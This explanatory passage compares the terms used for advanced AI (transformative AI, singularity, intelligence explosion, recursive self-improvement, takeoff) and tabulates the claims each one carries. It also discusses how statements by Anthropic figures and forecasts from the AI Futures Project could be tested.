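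The term "transformative AI" defines AI only by its effects. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI need not be smarter than people or design anything, and many competent, cheap systems might be enough.

The next table shows which of the four claims of the singularity hypothesis each name commits its user to.

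| Name | Machines surpass people | They design successors | Progress accelerates sharply | Nobody can foresee the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity, in Vinge's sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recursive self-improvement | No | Yes | No | No |
| Takeoff | Yes | No | Depends on the type | No |
| Transformative AI | No | No | Not necessarily | No |

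These differences explain an apparent dispute within Anthropic. In October Clark said that the singularity was here, and about six weeks later Amodei wrote that full recursive self-improvement did not exist. Both statements can be true, because Clark was talking about the pace of science and Amodei about machines building machines without people. Researchers would test Clark's claim by counting discoveries in many fields, and Amodei's by looking at who makes the decisions when a company trains its next model.

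A specific claim can also be shown to be wrong. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts may well be too bold, but they name an ability and a date, so by January 2028 people will know a good deal about how they turned out. If a forecast said only that "the singularity" would arrive by then, people could still be arguing years later about whether it had.
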